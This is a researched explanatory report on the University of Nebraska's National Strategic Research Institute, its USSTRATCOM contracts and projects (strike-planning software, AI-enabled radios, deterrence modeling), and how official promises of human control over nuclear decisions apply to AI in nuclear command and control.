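# The National Strategic Research Institute at Nebraska and artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

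## What is NSRI, and what does a nuclear command system do?

The National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI), founded in 2012, is a nonprofit institute at the University of Nebraska that does research for the U.S. military and other federal agencies. Its sponsor is United States Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which operates American nuclear forces from its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha. NSRI can draw on researchers from all four of the university's campuses.

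Some of NSRI's work relates to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and radio links through which the United States would detect an attack, advise the President and send orders to its nuclear forces. USSTRATCOM wants to use more artificial intelligence in NC3 and has promised that humans will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much NSRI contributes to that effort, because most public information about the institute comes from NSRI itself.

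NSRI is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC). The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, gives this status to 15 university-linked institutes to maintain particular research skills over the long term. In DVIDS's *Stratcom Research Partnership Tackles WMD Threat* (2013), a story from the military's news service, USSTRATCOM official Evan Hoapili said that a UARC sets a research university to work on a "specific, enduring, technical hard problem". For Nebraska, the problem was weapons of mass destruction. Hoapili discussed nuclear forensics, ways to detect chemical and biological agents, and faster decontamination after an attack, but not nuclear command.

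NSRI was the first UARC sponsored by a combatant command (one of the military's top operational headquarters), and in 2020 it was still the only one, according to NSRI's *New $92 million contract will expand University of Nebraska national defense research* (2020). NSRI (2026) reported that its director, Rick Evans, presented three strategic priorities to the university's regents, including retaining its UARC status and USSTRATCOM's sponsorship. The institute's strong interest in keeping both could bias its accounts of its own usefulness.

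### Contracts and task orders

USSTRATCOM pays for NSRI's research through indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts. Such a contract sets the terms and a spending ceiling but buys almost nothing by itself. University of Nebraska at Omaha's *University of Nebraska's NSRI Awarded $500 Million Contract to Accelerate Warfighter-Ready Solutions* (2026) describes the contract as "not a direct funding commitment". When a government office wants a study or a piece of software, it issues a task order that describes the job and funds it. The office can do this quickly because the vetting is already done.

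The August 2020 contract shows how far income can fall below a contract's ceiling. NSRI had reached the $92 million ceiling of its previous contract in 18 months, and USSTRATCOM gave it another with the same ceiling, committing $1,000 at signing. The government later raised the limit to $107 million. Yet by April 2025, with less than a year of ordering left, agencies had committed only $44.1 million, or 41 percent of the limit, according to *FA460020D0003*, a record on the federal contract data aggregator HigherGov. The award notice named nuclear detection, chemical and biological defense and "consequence management" as the subjects. The tasks listed in the record cover a broader range, including drug discovery and chemical detectors, but also mission planning, deterrence studies and an AI-enabled radio transceiver.

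The contract that NSRI announced on March 17, 2026 is far bigger, at $500 million. The Department of War's *Contracts for Feb. 13, 2026* (2026) had listed it a month earlier, under a slightly wrong name and with an extra digit in the amount. The correction reproduced in HigherGov's *FA460026D0001* gives the exact ceiling as $499,341,589. The department invited no competing bids and again committed $1,000 at the start. Agencies can place orders until February 2031, or until February 2036 if the government takes up a five-year option. They could order at most $500 million over those ten years, and the government has not guaranteed NSRI anything close to that.

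The institute's past output gives a better idea of its size. According to NSRI's *2024 biennial report highlights critical solutions, strategic partnerships & research capabilities* (2024), it had 65 active projects between July 2022 and June 2024, for 33 federal sponsors and with 62 Nebraska faculty and students. Since 2012 it had won 188 contracts worth $293 million and carried out $150 million of research. (In 2020 NSRI had already put its awards at $298 million, so the two totals must count different things.)

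Much of this has little to do with nuclear command. One of NSRI's five focus areas is "Strategic Deterrence & Nuclear Programs". The others are chemical and biological threats, medical countermeasures, training exercises, and the security of food, agriculture and the environment. NSRI did not break down the money by area when it announced the report. In 2026, the University of Nebraska at Omaha listed five recent projects as examples of what the earlier contracts had paid for. Four concerned radiation, infection or protection against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and the fifth concerned military use of the electromagnetic spectrum. NC3 and AI are probably a modest share of the portfolio, though nobody outside NSRI can calculate it.

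### From warning to order

The command system that this share of the work might serve is made up of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). All of them must meet a pair of requirements known as "always/never", which Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe as being in tension in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch if the President orders one, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the President's authority.

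If another country launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles through the middle of their flight. The warning system requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, to agree. The military calls this dual phenomenology. A fault or a trick of the light that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

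In the next stage, assessment, computers work out where each missile is heading and how long it will take, and compare the tracks with intelligence data to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Analysts check the results. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the alert passing over secure channels to command centers such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officers review it against further sources. The officers have little time, since even the first Soviet intercontinental missiles could reach the United States in under thirty minutes.

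If the warning holds up, officials and commanders confer with the President, and USSTRATCOM supplies the military options. Staff use planning software to prepare and revise plans for the use of nuclear weapons, and they do much of this work before any crisis begins. Commanders can also run "what if" simulations on related tools. The planning software does not launch weapons, but it affects which options reach the President and what consequences the staff attach to them, so an error in it could matter a great deal.

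The President alone decides. Advisers can counsel for or against, but the authority to use nuclear weapons belongs to no one else.

After the President gives an order, software helps compose a coded instruction called an Emergency Action Message. USSTRATCOM's Global Operations Center can send it to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who confirm that it is authentic and carry it out. Aircraft serve as flying command posts in case an attack destroys the centers on the ground.

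Radio links carry sensor data into this chain and orders out of it. Submarines are hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. The Navy uses very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, whose signals go some way below the surface, but the link is one-way. If those sites were lost, E-6B aircraft could receive an order and rebroadcast it. Other traffic goes by satellites hardened to keep working through jamming and nuclear effects.

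Saltini and colleagues stress that most NC3 equipment also supports conventional operations. This makes NSRI's role harder to trace, because a project on military radio or databases may serve nuclear command without being described that way in any announcement. Other projects may sound nuclear but have no connection to the command system.

### Modernization and the NC3 Enterprise Center

The armed services are now replacing much of this equipment. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade to the 1980s. The services had built the system piece by piece, each for its own purposes, and after the Cold War the government turned its attention to counterterrorism while the hardware aged. The E-4B, the President's airborne command center, is a modified Boeing 747. The Air Force received the original version in the 1970s.

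The system needs replacing because of new threats as well as its age. Russia and China are developing weapons that could disable satellites, cyberattack was hardly a concern when engineers designed most of the system, and hypersonic missiles are harder to track and leave less time to decide. The many purchases planned so far include new warning satellites, new communications satellites and successors to both command aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office expects the department to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernizing NC3 from 2025 through 2034. In August 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of USSTRATCOM, called the wider nuclear program a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort (Salem, 2026, *STRATCOM*).

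NC3 also had a management problem. A 2015 review described NC3 systems as "fractured and ill-defined", according to Malone's *AFNWC's NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary*. Responsibility was split among the services and commands. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the commander of USSTRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3, and USSTRATCOM formed the NC3 Enterprise Center to carry out that role. U.S. Strategic Command's *USSTRATCOM announces initial operational capability of NC3 Enterprise Center* dates the center's formal start to April 3, 2019.

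The center looks after NC3 as a whole. Its staff set requirements, work out how the parts should fit together, analyze the system's performance, and plan what should replace the current equipment, while the Air Force, Navy and Space Force still develop and buy the aircraft and satellites. Its first director, Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, said in a statement carried by Defense Daily that the purpose was to "break down stovepipes", military slang for programs run separately without coordination. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* describes the center's more recent invitation to businesses and universities to join an NC3 Innovation Alliance. A university institute sponsored by USSTRATCOM is an obvious candidate for such work with the center, but that does not show that it has done any.

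### Automation, AI and the person who decides

People use "AI in nuclear command" to refer to several different technologies. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which programmers write the rules and the same input always produces the same output. Missile warning has worked this way for decades. Software applies fixed rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to human operators to validate. Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect and predict.

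In machine learning, by contrast, a program derives its patterns from data. It can pick up patterns that no programmer thought to write down, but it may fail in situations unlike those in its training data, and there are no real data on nuclear attack. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors that operators previously had to view in separate systems.

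Language models are also a kind of machine learning. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text so that they can summarize, answer questions or write plans, though they sometimes state mistakes confidently. Evidence of their use in NC3 is thin. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already entering the system, and cite OpenAI's work with the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories and Anthropic's classified tests with the Department of Energy. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command system. A realistic use in NC3, though not a known program, would be to condense incoming intelligence reports for a duty officer.

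The type of software does not determine how much authority it has. A few lines of rule-based code could in principle fire a missile, while an advanced language model might only shorten reports. We therefore also need to distinguish decision support from delegated action. Decision support is software that gathers, sorts, models or presents information for a person who then decides, such as the programs at USSTRATCOM that lay out options and their consequences. In delegated action, people let the system take a step by itself. American warning computers already do this in a small way. When sensor readings cross a preset threshold and an independent sensor confirms them, the computers raise the alert without waiting for a person.

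Two further terms describe a person's role when a system can act. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The software that composes launch messages, for example, produces an authenticated order only after a human has made the decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A hypothetical NC3 example is a network that reroutes messages around a jammed satellite in a fraction of a second, with an operator able to override it. Few people would object to that, but if a launch order were handled the same way, the operator would have to notice a mistake and stop it before the message reached the crews.

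## What has NSRI done on nuclear command, planning software and AI?

NSRI has announced one project explicitly about NC3 and did not mention AI when describing it. The institute has also worked for years on the software USSTRATCOM uses to plan nuclear strikes, again with no public mention of AI. Its documented AI research is about radios. Mehmet Can Vuran, a computer scientist at the university's Lincoln campus, was on the NC3 project team and now leads the radio research.

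### The NC3 team of 2020

In June 2020, a team of nine began to work out what the University of Nebraska could offer the NC3 Enterprise Center. Andrew Harms, an electrical engineer, led the team. It also included computer scientists, a public policy researcher, the head of a space law program, and James Taylor, who directed NSRI's work on USSTRATCOM mission systems.

According to NSRI, the team would survey the university's existing skills in modeling and simulation that could apply to NC3, hold workshops and meetings with customers, and look for ways to fill the gaps. NSRI hoped to form a standing research group that could take on work for the Enterprise Center. The university funded the project through its Collaboration Initiative, a grant program, but NSRI did not give the amount.

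NSRI's announcement referred to an operating environment "that spans from 2030 to 2080". The Enterprise Center has to plan for that period, but the nine researchers were not designing a command system for 2080.

The team expected to finish in fall 2021. NSRI appears to have published no result and has not publicly named any project that grew out of the survey. The team may have reported to USSTRATCOM privately, or the work may have gradually stopped. NSRI still lists "NC3 research" among its contributions on its web page *Strategic Deterrence & Nuclear Programs*, but does not describe the research.

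### Strike-planning software

NSRI's work on USSTRATCOM's planning software, the Mission Planning and Analysis System (MPAS), is much better documented. *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, an Air Force article (Welsh, 2014), called MPAS the country's comprehensive system for "developing fully executable nuclear plans and options". At the time, some of its software dated from the 1980s. MPAS was part of a larger planning network of 17 applications from five contractors, according to *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software* (Newell). All 17 had to work together, so any new tool had to be made compatible with the others.

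NSRI has helped with this since 2017 for the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys the software. The work is part of an upgrade called Increment 5, whose aims include better cybersecurity and "Enhanced Consequence Analysis", meaning a fuller account of what nuclear detonations would do. NSRI's specialists explained how weapons effects occur and how they affect planning. Its analysts supported working groups on cybersecurity and drew prototype layouts showing how users would move through the system. In late 2023 the Air Force awarded another $4 million, which NSRI said brought its total to $13 million.

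The main reported result is a summer 2023 operational test of tools that calculate the effects of nuclear weapons, after their integration with MPAS. The tools were developed by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. NSRI called the test successful but released no measurements. When it announced the $4 million award, NSRI said it had "supported" the milestone, but its later summary, *Supporting Command Strategy*, refers to NSRI "conducting" the test and credits the integration to an "NSRI-led team". The first description is safer to rely on.

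Neither account mentions AI. Software can calculate blast or fallout with fixed formulas, so the phrase "consequence analysis" gives no reason to assume machine learning.

NSRI (2026) listed an exhibit called "Strategic Mission Planning and Executive System: Database Modernization" at USSTRATCOM's August 2026 Deterrence Symposium. This is almost certainly the Air Force's Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES), with "Executive" written in place of "Execution". HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a summary of budget documents, describes SMPES as a merger of six programs, including MPAS. Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System* calls it a follow-on to Increment 5. NSRI's MPAS work therefore probably continues under a new program name.

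SMPES covers more of the command chain than MPAS. Its other parts include software for planning and executing nuclear operations from fixed and mobile sites, displays of the status of missiles, bombers and submarines, and a module for nuclear command conferences. NSRI gave only the exhibit's title, so it is unclear which database NSRI is modernizing, how much money is involved, or whether the work includes AI. Better-organized data would make machine learning easier to add later, but a planning system from the 1980s would need a better database even without AI.

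### Data analysis for USSTRATCOM

Dustin White, an economist at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, has done more routine data work. NSRI (2021) announced a 12-month, $150,000 contract under which White and two colleagues would streamline USSTRATCOM's personnel databases and deliver a dashboard by October 2021. White had already worked on a database of equipment and resources. His faculty profile lists an unclassified data project for J4, USSTRATCOM's logistics staff, from May 2018 to May 2019, and a classified one with no end date.

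NSRI said the personnel project would use patterns in the data to anticipate problems, but did not specify whether that meant machine learning or a few simple statistics. In a profile by NSRI (2021), White said of the project, "We don't create tech that wins wars."

White's later work is closer to nuclear strategy. In June 2022 White won a seed grant to study whether deterrence is more or less stable among three nuclear powers (the United States, Russia and China) than between two. The University of Nebraska at Omaha (2022) said its business college would use the grant to pursue a larger aim of applying game theory and simulation for USSTRATCOM. By 2026 White was saying the group's "behavioral modeling and decision-making tools" directly support strategic deterrence, but the university did not identify the tools or their users.

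### Radios that use AI

USSTRATCOM is funding AI research at NSRI in one clearly documented case. It awarded nearly $1.7 million for "AI Enabled Transceivers for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Applications" (Ideus, 2024, *Vuran, NSRI developing AI for USSTRATCOM to maximize electromagnetic spectrum*). A transceiver is a radio that both sends and receives. Vuran leads the three-year project, which held its kickoff meeting in October 2024.

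Phones, Wi-Fi, broadcasters, radars and military radios all need frequencies, and regulators have traditionally reserved fixed bands for particular users. At any given time and place, some of those bands are idle while others are crowded. With dynamic sharing, a radio finds an idle band, uses it, and moves when the band's main user returns. Armed forces also want this ability because an enemy may jam the frequency they are using. Allen Geist, who directs NSRI's spectrum research, says in *Nebraska Experts Work the Spectrum*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, that receivers used to identify a signal by looking it up in a library supplied by the intelligence agencies, but signals now change too quickly for that to work.

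The project's methods include language-model designs, convolutional networks (which look for local patterns in data) and reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and reward). After the first year, NSRI (2026) reported that the team had found ways to work around the shortage of radio training data and had developed radios that sense the spectrum around them. The next step was sharing spectrum in "contested environments", where someone may be interfering deliberately. NSRI rated the project "on target" but gave no performance figures.

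Vuran's laboratory has published figures for related work with other sponsors. One line of this work uses complex-valued neural networks, for which the Navy gave Vuran a separate three-year grant of $430,000, according to NSRI (2023).

These networks suit radio because a digital receiver records each sample of a wave as a pair of numbers, which engineers write as one complex number, a + bi, where i² = −1. If we plot the pair as a point, its distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the phase, which is how far the wave has got through its cycle. The sample 3 + 4i has amplitude √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. Multiplying it by i gives 3i + 4i² = −4 + 3i, which has the same amplitude but a phase of about 143 degrees, a turn of exactly 90 degrees.

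Multiplying by any other complex number also scales the amplitude and shifts the phase. A radio wave changes in much the same way as it travels to the receiver, because distance weakens it and a longer path delays it, which shifts its phase. Many transmitters also encode their data in phase shifts. In a complex-valued network, the adjustable weights are complex numbers, so multiplying by a weight scales the amplitude and shifts the phase.

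*Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* (2025) explains that an ordinary network normally receives the two parts of each sample as separate real numbers. It can still learn the 90-degree turn, but it needs four weights (0, −1, 1 and 0) to compute −4 and 3 from 3 and 4. It must learn all four from data, and most other sets of four weights would distort the sample instead of turning it. The complex network needs one weight made of two numbers, which can only scale and turn the sample. Researchers have nevertheless made little use of complex networks, possibly because common programming tools have supported them poorly.

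In *I Can't Believe It's Not Real*, Shin and Vuran (2025) tested the idea under the Navy grant. Their program takes a 20-megahertz slice of spectrum, splits it into its component frequencies and marks which ones carry a signal. On recordings from the laboratory's outdoor test network in Lincoln, it was 99.9 percent accurate, against 90.7 percent for a similar real-valued network. It matched that network's best accuracy after two passes through the training data, compared with 27 for the real-valued network. On simulated signals, its lead over the best rival was much smaller, at 99.4 percent to 99.0. Converting an existing network to complex numbers did not work well on its own, and Shin and Vuran had to devise new training measures.

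The real-valued networks received only the strength of the signal at each frequency, while the complex-valued one also received the phase, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from complex arithmetic. A fairer comparison would have given a real-valued network both the real and imaginary parts of each number.

In *Large Spectrum Models (LSMs)*, Lunar and Vuran (2026) trained scaled-down versions of five language-model designs on radio measurements instead of text. The National Science Foundation helped fund the research. The models treat each power level, rounded to a whole decibel, as a word. They read about half a second of activity on a frequency and predict the next half second, but they can't write a sentence or advise a commander. In the two most changeable bands, the best two models had typical errors below 2.3 decibels, compared with about 7 decibels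 for an older kind of network.

No published account of the USSTRATCOM project links it to NC3. Ideus named the possible users as USSTRATCOM's spectrum operations center, the wider department, the Federal Communications Commission and industry. The laboratory's main collection of recordings starts at 54 megahertz, more than a thousand times the very low frequencies used to reach submarines. The research could later be applied to nuclear command, since nuclear orders travel by radio and Geist's program is in NSRI's nuclear division.

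NSRI had two other spectrum projects in 2025. In one, worth $871,526, it evaluated instruments and data collection for a USSTRATCOM center at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The other was a nine-month study of how the military should plan electromagnetic attacks on an opponent's command, communications and targeting systems. Geist told AFCEA that NSRI was using AI to pick out signals in its work with Nellis, though NSRI's summary of the Nellis project mentions only technical reports.

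### The deterrence model

Michelle Black, a political scientist at the Omaha campus, has been developing the multi-actor deterrence analysis methodology (MADAM) since 2019, at first with NATO funding. *Multi-Actor Deterrence* (Black and Obradovic, 2022) starts from the Cold War definition of deterrence, in which one state persuades another not to act by threatening to harm it or deny it a benefit. The paper argues that deterrence now involves many states and other groups, whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap.

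The published concept suggests starting with a list of everyone who matters to the outcome, including non-state groups. The analyst then sets out each actor's interests, strengths and weaknesses, and what that actor believes it would gain or lose by acting. Finally, the analyst examines how a move aimed at one actor changes the others' calculations.

An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose country A would gain 10 points from attacking a satellite, and NATO threatens a response that would lose A 12. On those numbers alone, A should hold back. Now suppose country B promises A aid worth 5 if NATO responds. A's loss from the response falls to 7, so attacking would leave it 3 points ahead. NATO could deter A again by raising the threatened loss to 20, but B might take this as preparation for war and put its own forces on alert.

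Black's group has tried the method on quite different problems. Black and eight students tested it with NATO in 2020. In December 2022, FBI agents and analysts used it to study threats to farming in Nebraska and Iowa, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Nebraska Deterrence Lab Hosts Experiment with Regional FBI Agents* (2023). The method now has its own laboratory and a decision-support application.

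MADAM's most prominent test was a NATO wargame on deterrence in space, held in The Hague from April 29 to May 2, 2024. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a university laboratory that took part, counted 37 participants from nine countries. NSRI says that Black and a colleague, Deanna House, tested MADAM while helping to develop the wargame series. It does not explain whether the players used the model or the designers used it to build the scenario, and it has not reported how well the model performed. NSRI does not describe MADAM as AI, and the Nebraska Deterrence Lab calls both the method and the application proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how the software weighs one actor against another.

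### Exercises

NSRI also runs exercises in which people play out a crisis. In 2025 it led experts from Australia, Japan and South Korea through a workshop and a wargame on escalation. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency wanted to know what these allies need to feel confident of American protection. NSRI said it would analyze the experts' views but has not published any findings, and it mentioned no use of AI.

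AI had a minor role in a 2026 exercise at the Strategic Deterrence Coalition's annual symposium in Alexandria, Virginia. Young professionals acted as a senior decision committee during an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. They argued over how to respond, when the conflict would escalate and what to signal to allies. NSRI credited a staff member with "AI-enabled visual content" for the session, but did not report that AI played a side, advised the committee or judged the moves.

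### What the public record cannot show

The institute has an AI working group, but the group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*, is an unfinished draft. The space for members' names is empty, and the achievements section still has an editor's note that reads "I would need a cool photo for each highlight." The page lists "Decision Support & Behavior Prediction" and "Battlefield Communications" among current priorities, and both could bear on nuclear command. Because the page is unfinished, they are better read as subjects that interested someone at NSRI than as projects.

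The lack of any announced project on AI in NC3 is only weak evidence that none exists. White's profile shows that Nebraska researchers do classified work for USSTRATCOM, and Vuran declined to give AFCEA details of the radio project because of national security. NSRI also chooses what to announce. Its notices tend to cover awards and events, and seldom report what a sponsor did with the finished product. For instance, they show that the Air Force paid for work on MPAS, but not whether it has changed planners' conclusions.

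Much of this could be settled by reading the task orders, the report on the 2023 test, whatever the NC3 team delivered in 2021, and a list of any machine-learning components in SMPES. Some of these documents are probably classified.

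## How does NSRI's work fit USSTRATCOM's promise of human control?

Everything NSRI is publicly known to have done is consistent with USSTRATCOM's promise of human control. That is a weak test because the promise allows almost any use of AI short of letting software order a launch. Officials have worded the promise differently over the years, and some versions cover much more of the command chain than others.

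### The statements in order

The usual wording of this promise comes from the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The department promised that a person would stay "in the loop" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise does not mention AI. It closes a passage on accidental war, in which the department also said that the most plausible crises would leave time for full deliberation.

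Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a 2022 United Nations working paper, again without mentioning AI. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, adds that the State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI and then removed it. The published declaration has no reference to nuclear weapons.

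General Anthony Cotton, then the head of USSTRATCOM, applied the idea to AI in a speech at an intelligence technology conference in Omaha on October 28, 2024. He said that AI would improve the command's decisions but that "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop" (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He also said USSTRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for leaders who have to respond quickly.

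Less than three weeks later, on November 16, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

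Congress added its own version of this promise in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires "positive human actions".

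In testimony that Shanahan quotes, Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that USSTRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. A year later Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads the command, described AI as "now integral" to USSTRATCOM's mission in his posture statement, the written account a commander gives Congress. He said AI would not replace the human decision-making critical to "advising and executing" presidential directives.

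Correll returned to the subject in Tampa on Tuesday, August 11, 2026, at that year's edition of the conference where Cotton had spoken (GovCIO's *IT Leaders Tackle Integrated Deterrence at DoDIIS 2026* (2026) gives the conference dates as August 9–12). GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll wanted AI for warning, decision support and wargaming, and asked how to develop it in a way that "preserves human judgment". The report also states more firmly that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, but this is the reporter's paraphrase. Correll said the work was urgent because the first country to harness AI responsibly, from sensing through to command and control, would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll also warned that adversaries could use AI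 in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks".

### Which of these still bind anyone?

Very few of the promises of human control are legally binding. A posture review is an administration's policy, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress. Correll's 2026 statement is close to the 2022 sentence, which suggests that the wording outlasted the administration that wrote it. Speeches and testimony have no legal force, though a commander can hold subordinates to them. Shanahan calls the Biden–Xi understanding nonbinding.

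Section 1638 is law, but it is weakly worded. Its opening part is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion. The policy statement that follows uses "should not" and sets no penalty, reporting duty or test. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, overstates the section by summarizing it as one that "requires" AI not to compromise safeguards.

The Biden administration had a firmer rule. A framework that accompanied its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop described in the 2022 review. In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The prohibition remains in force only if the new memorandum, NSPM-11, or the rules made under it repeat it. Trump also ordered the department to update its directive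 on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because that directive concerns weapons, it would be poorly suited to governing planning software.

The defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, does not seem to have added anything on this point. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the act's main nuclear provisions and mentions none on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) covers its main AI provisions and mentions none on nuclear weapons. Both could have missed a relevant clause in an act of that size.

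A general AI provision requires the department to design a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028, but its exclusions may matter here. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, "major" means at least 500 users a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. Strike-planning software may well have fewer users, and a prototype at a university institute would fall outside the mandatory assessments whatever its purpose.

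Congress may yet pass a stricter law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act, but in the Senate only the committee had acted, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

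### What the words rule out

All of these statements would rule out letting a machine decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. They differ on the steps before and after that decision.

Missile warning is the hardest case. A warning is surely critical to "informing" the President, so the 2022 review, read literally, requires a person to approve each important step. Yet American warning computers already raise some alerts by themselves. The department presumably counts the officers' review of the alert as the critical action and the alert itself as routine, but the sentence does not define "critical".

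Correll's version is looser in two ways. "Advising" normally describes what people do in a conference, whereas sensors and databases can "inform". Correll also promised only that AI would not replace human decision-making, which doesn't cover jobs that software already does automatically, because they involve no human decision to replace. But Correll may have been paraphrasing a familiar line, and nothing suggests that the command meant to announce a new policy.

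For the planning of strike options, the promise rules out almost nothing. If a model picks targets, compares plans and drafts a list, and an officer signs it, a human was still in the loop and AI replaced nobody's final judgment. In section 1638, Congress listed more efficient planning among AI's opportunities because it could reduce the risk of collateral damage. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 to ban using AI for nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee did not adopt that part, according to the Arms Control Association.

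The delivery of orders has better protection. Both the 2022 review and Correll's statement extend to "executing" what the President decides, and section 1638 specifically covers the validation of messages. Software can still compose and route a message after a person has ordered it. The Biden–Xi wording does not reach this step at all, since it concerns only the decision to use the weapons. (Shanahan's article describes the two presidents as having also agreed on the "execution" of launches, which is more than the American readout contains.)

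### Where NSRI's projects fall

Military doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management includes assigning, training and supplying the forces, and force direction means carrying out the President's decision. The table sorts NSRI's known projects by function. The placements are inferences from public descriptions, and neither NSRI nor USSTRATCOM has endorsed them.

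| NSRI project | Step of the chain | AI publicly reported? | Distance from the launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-effects tools for MPAS | Planning | No | Near: the results can affect which options reach the President |
| Database work, probably for SMPES | Planning, possibly also force direction | No | Probably near, but the database is unidentified |
| Deterrence model (MADAM) | Planning, if USSTRATCOM uses it | No | Middle: could inform advice on how an enemy would react |
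| AI-enabled radio | Communications, if anyone adapts it for NC3 | Yes | Far: would carry data or orders without choosing them |
| Personnel and logistics data | Force management | Unclear | Far |
| Survey of university skills for NC3 | None in particular | No | Far |

The only NSRI project with well-documented AI is not closely related to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no AI has been publicly reported in the projects that are. NSRI has no known project in situation monitoring, the function that includes assessing possible threats, although Correll strongly emphasized AI for warning in the Tampa speech.

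### Does supporting people keep the promise?

NSRI's work is arguably consistent with human control because its software calculates, stores or transmits information, and a person then decides. No public document describes an NSRI system that could release a weapon or issue an order. The recent promises are about AI, and no one has reported any AI in most of the projects, so the promises hardly apply to them.

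The radio is an exception because it is meant to change frequency without waiting for an operator, though it seems the most harmless item in the table. If the military ever used such a radio to carry launch orders, their arrival might depend on a step that software took without a person's approval. Someone who read "all actions critical to … executing" literally could call that a breach of the 2022 promise, though most people would think the radio was simply working well. The example suggests that the literal wording is too broad, and that in practice officials must be applying a narrower rule which they have not published.

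A more serious objection is that a support tool can settle much of a decision before any person makes it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a study from INSS at the National Defense University, argues that AI systems filter what commanders see and so shape "the set of feasible options." The study concerns military command in general. Shanahan makes the argument about nuclear command, and worries most about AI in neighboring systems such as intelligence and conventional surveillance, because the people deciding may not know that it has influenced their picture of events.

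A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with planning software. Suppose a tool hides any option that its fallout model predicts would kill more than 100,000 people. One option would kill 80,000, but the model overestimates the deaths by 50 percent, so the tool records 120,000 and hides it. Another would kill 150,000, but the model predicts only 75,000, so the tool lists it. Officers approve the list and the President chooses freely from it. Every official version of the promise has been kept, even though the list omits an option that met the limit and includes one that exceeded it.

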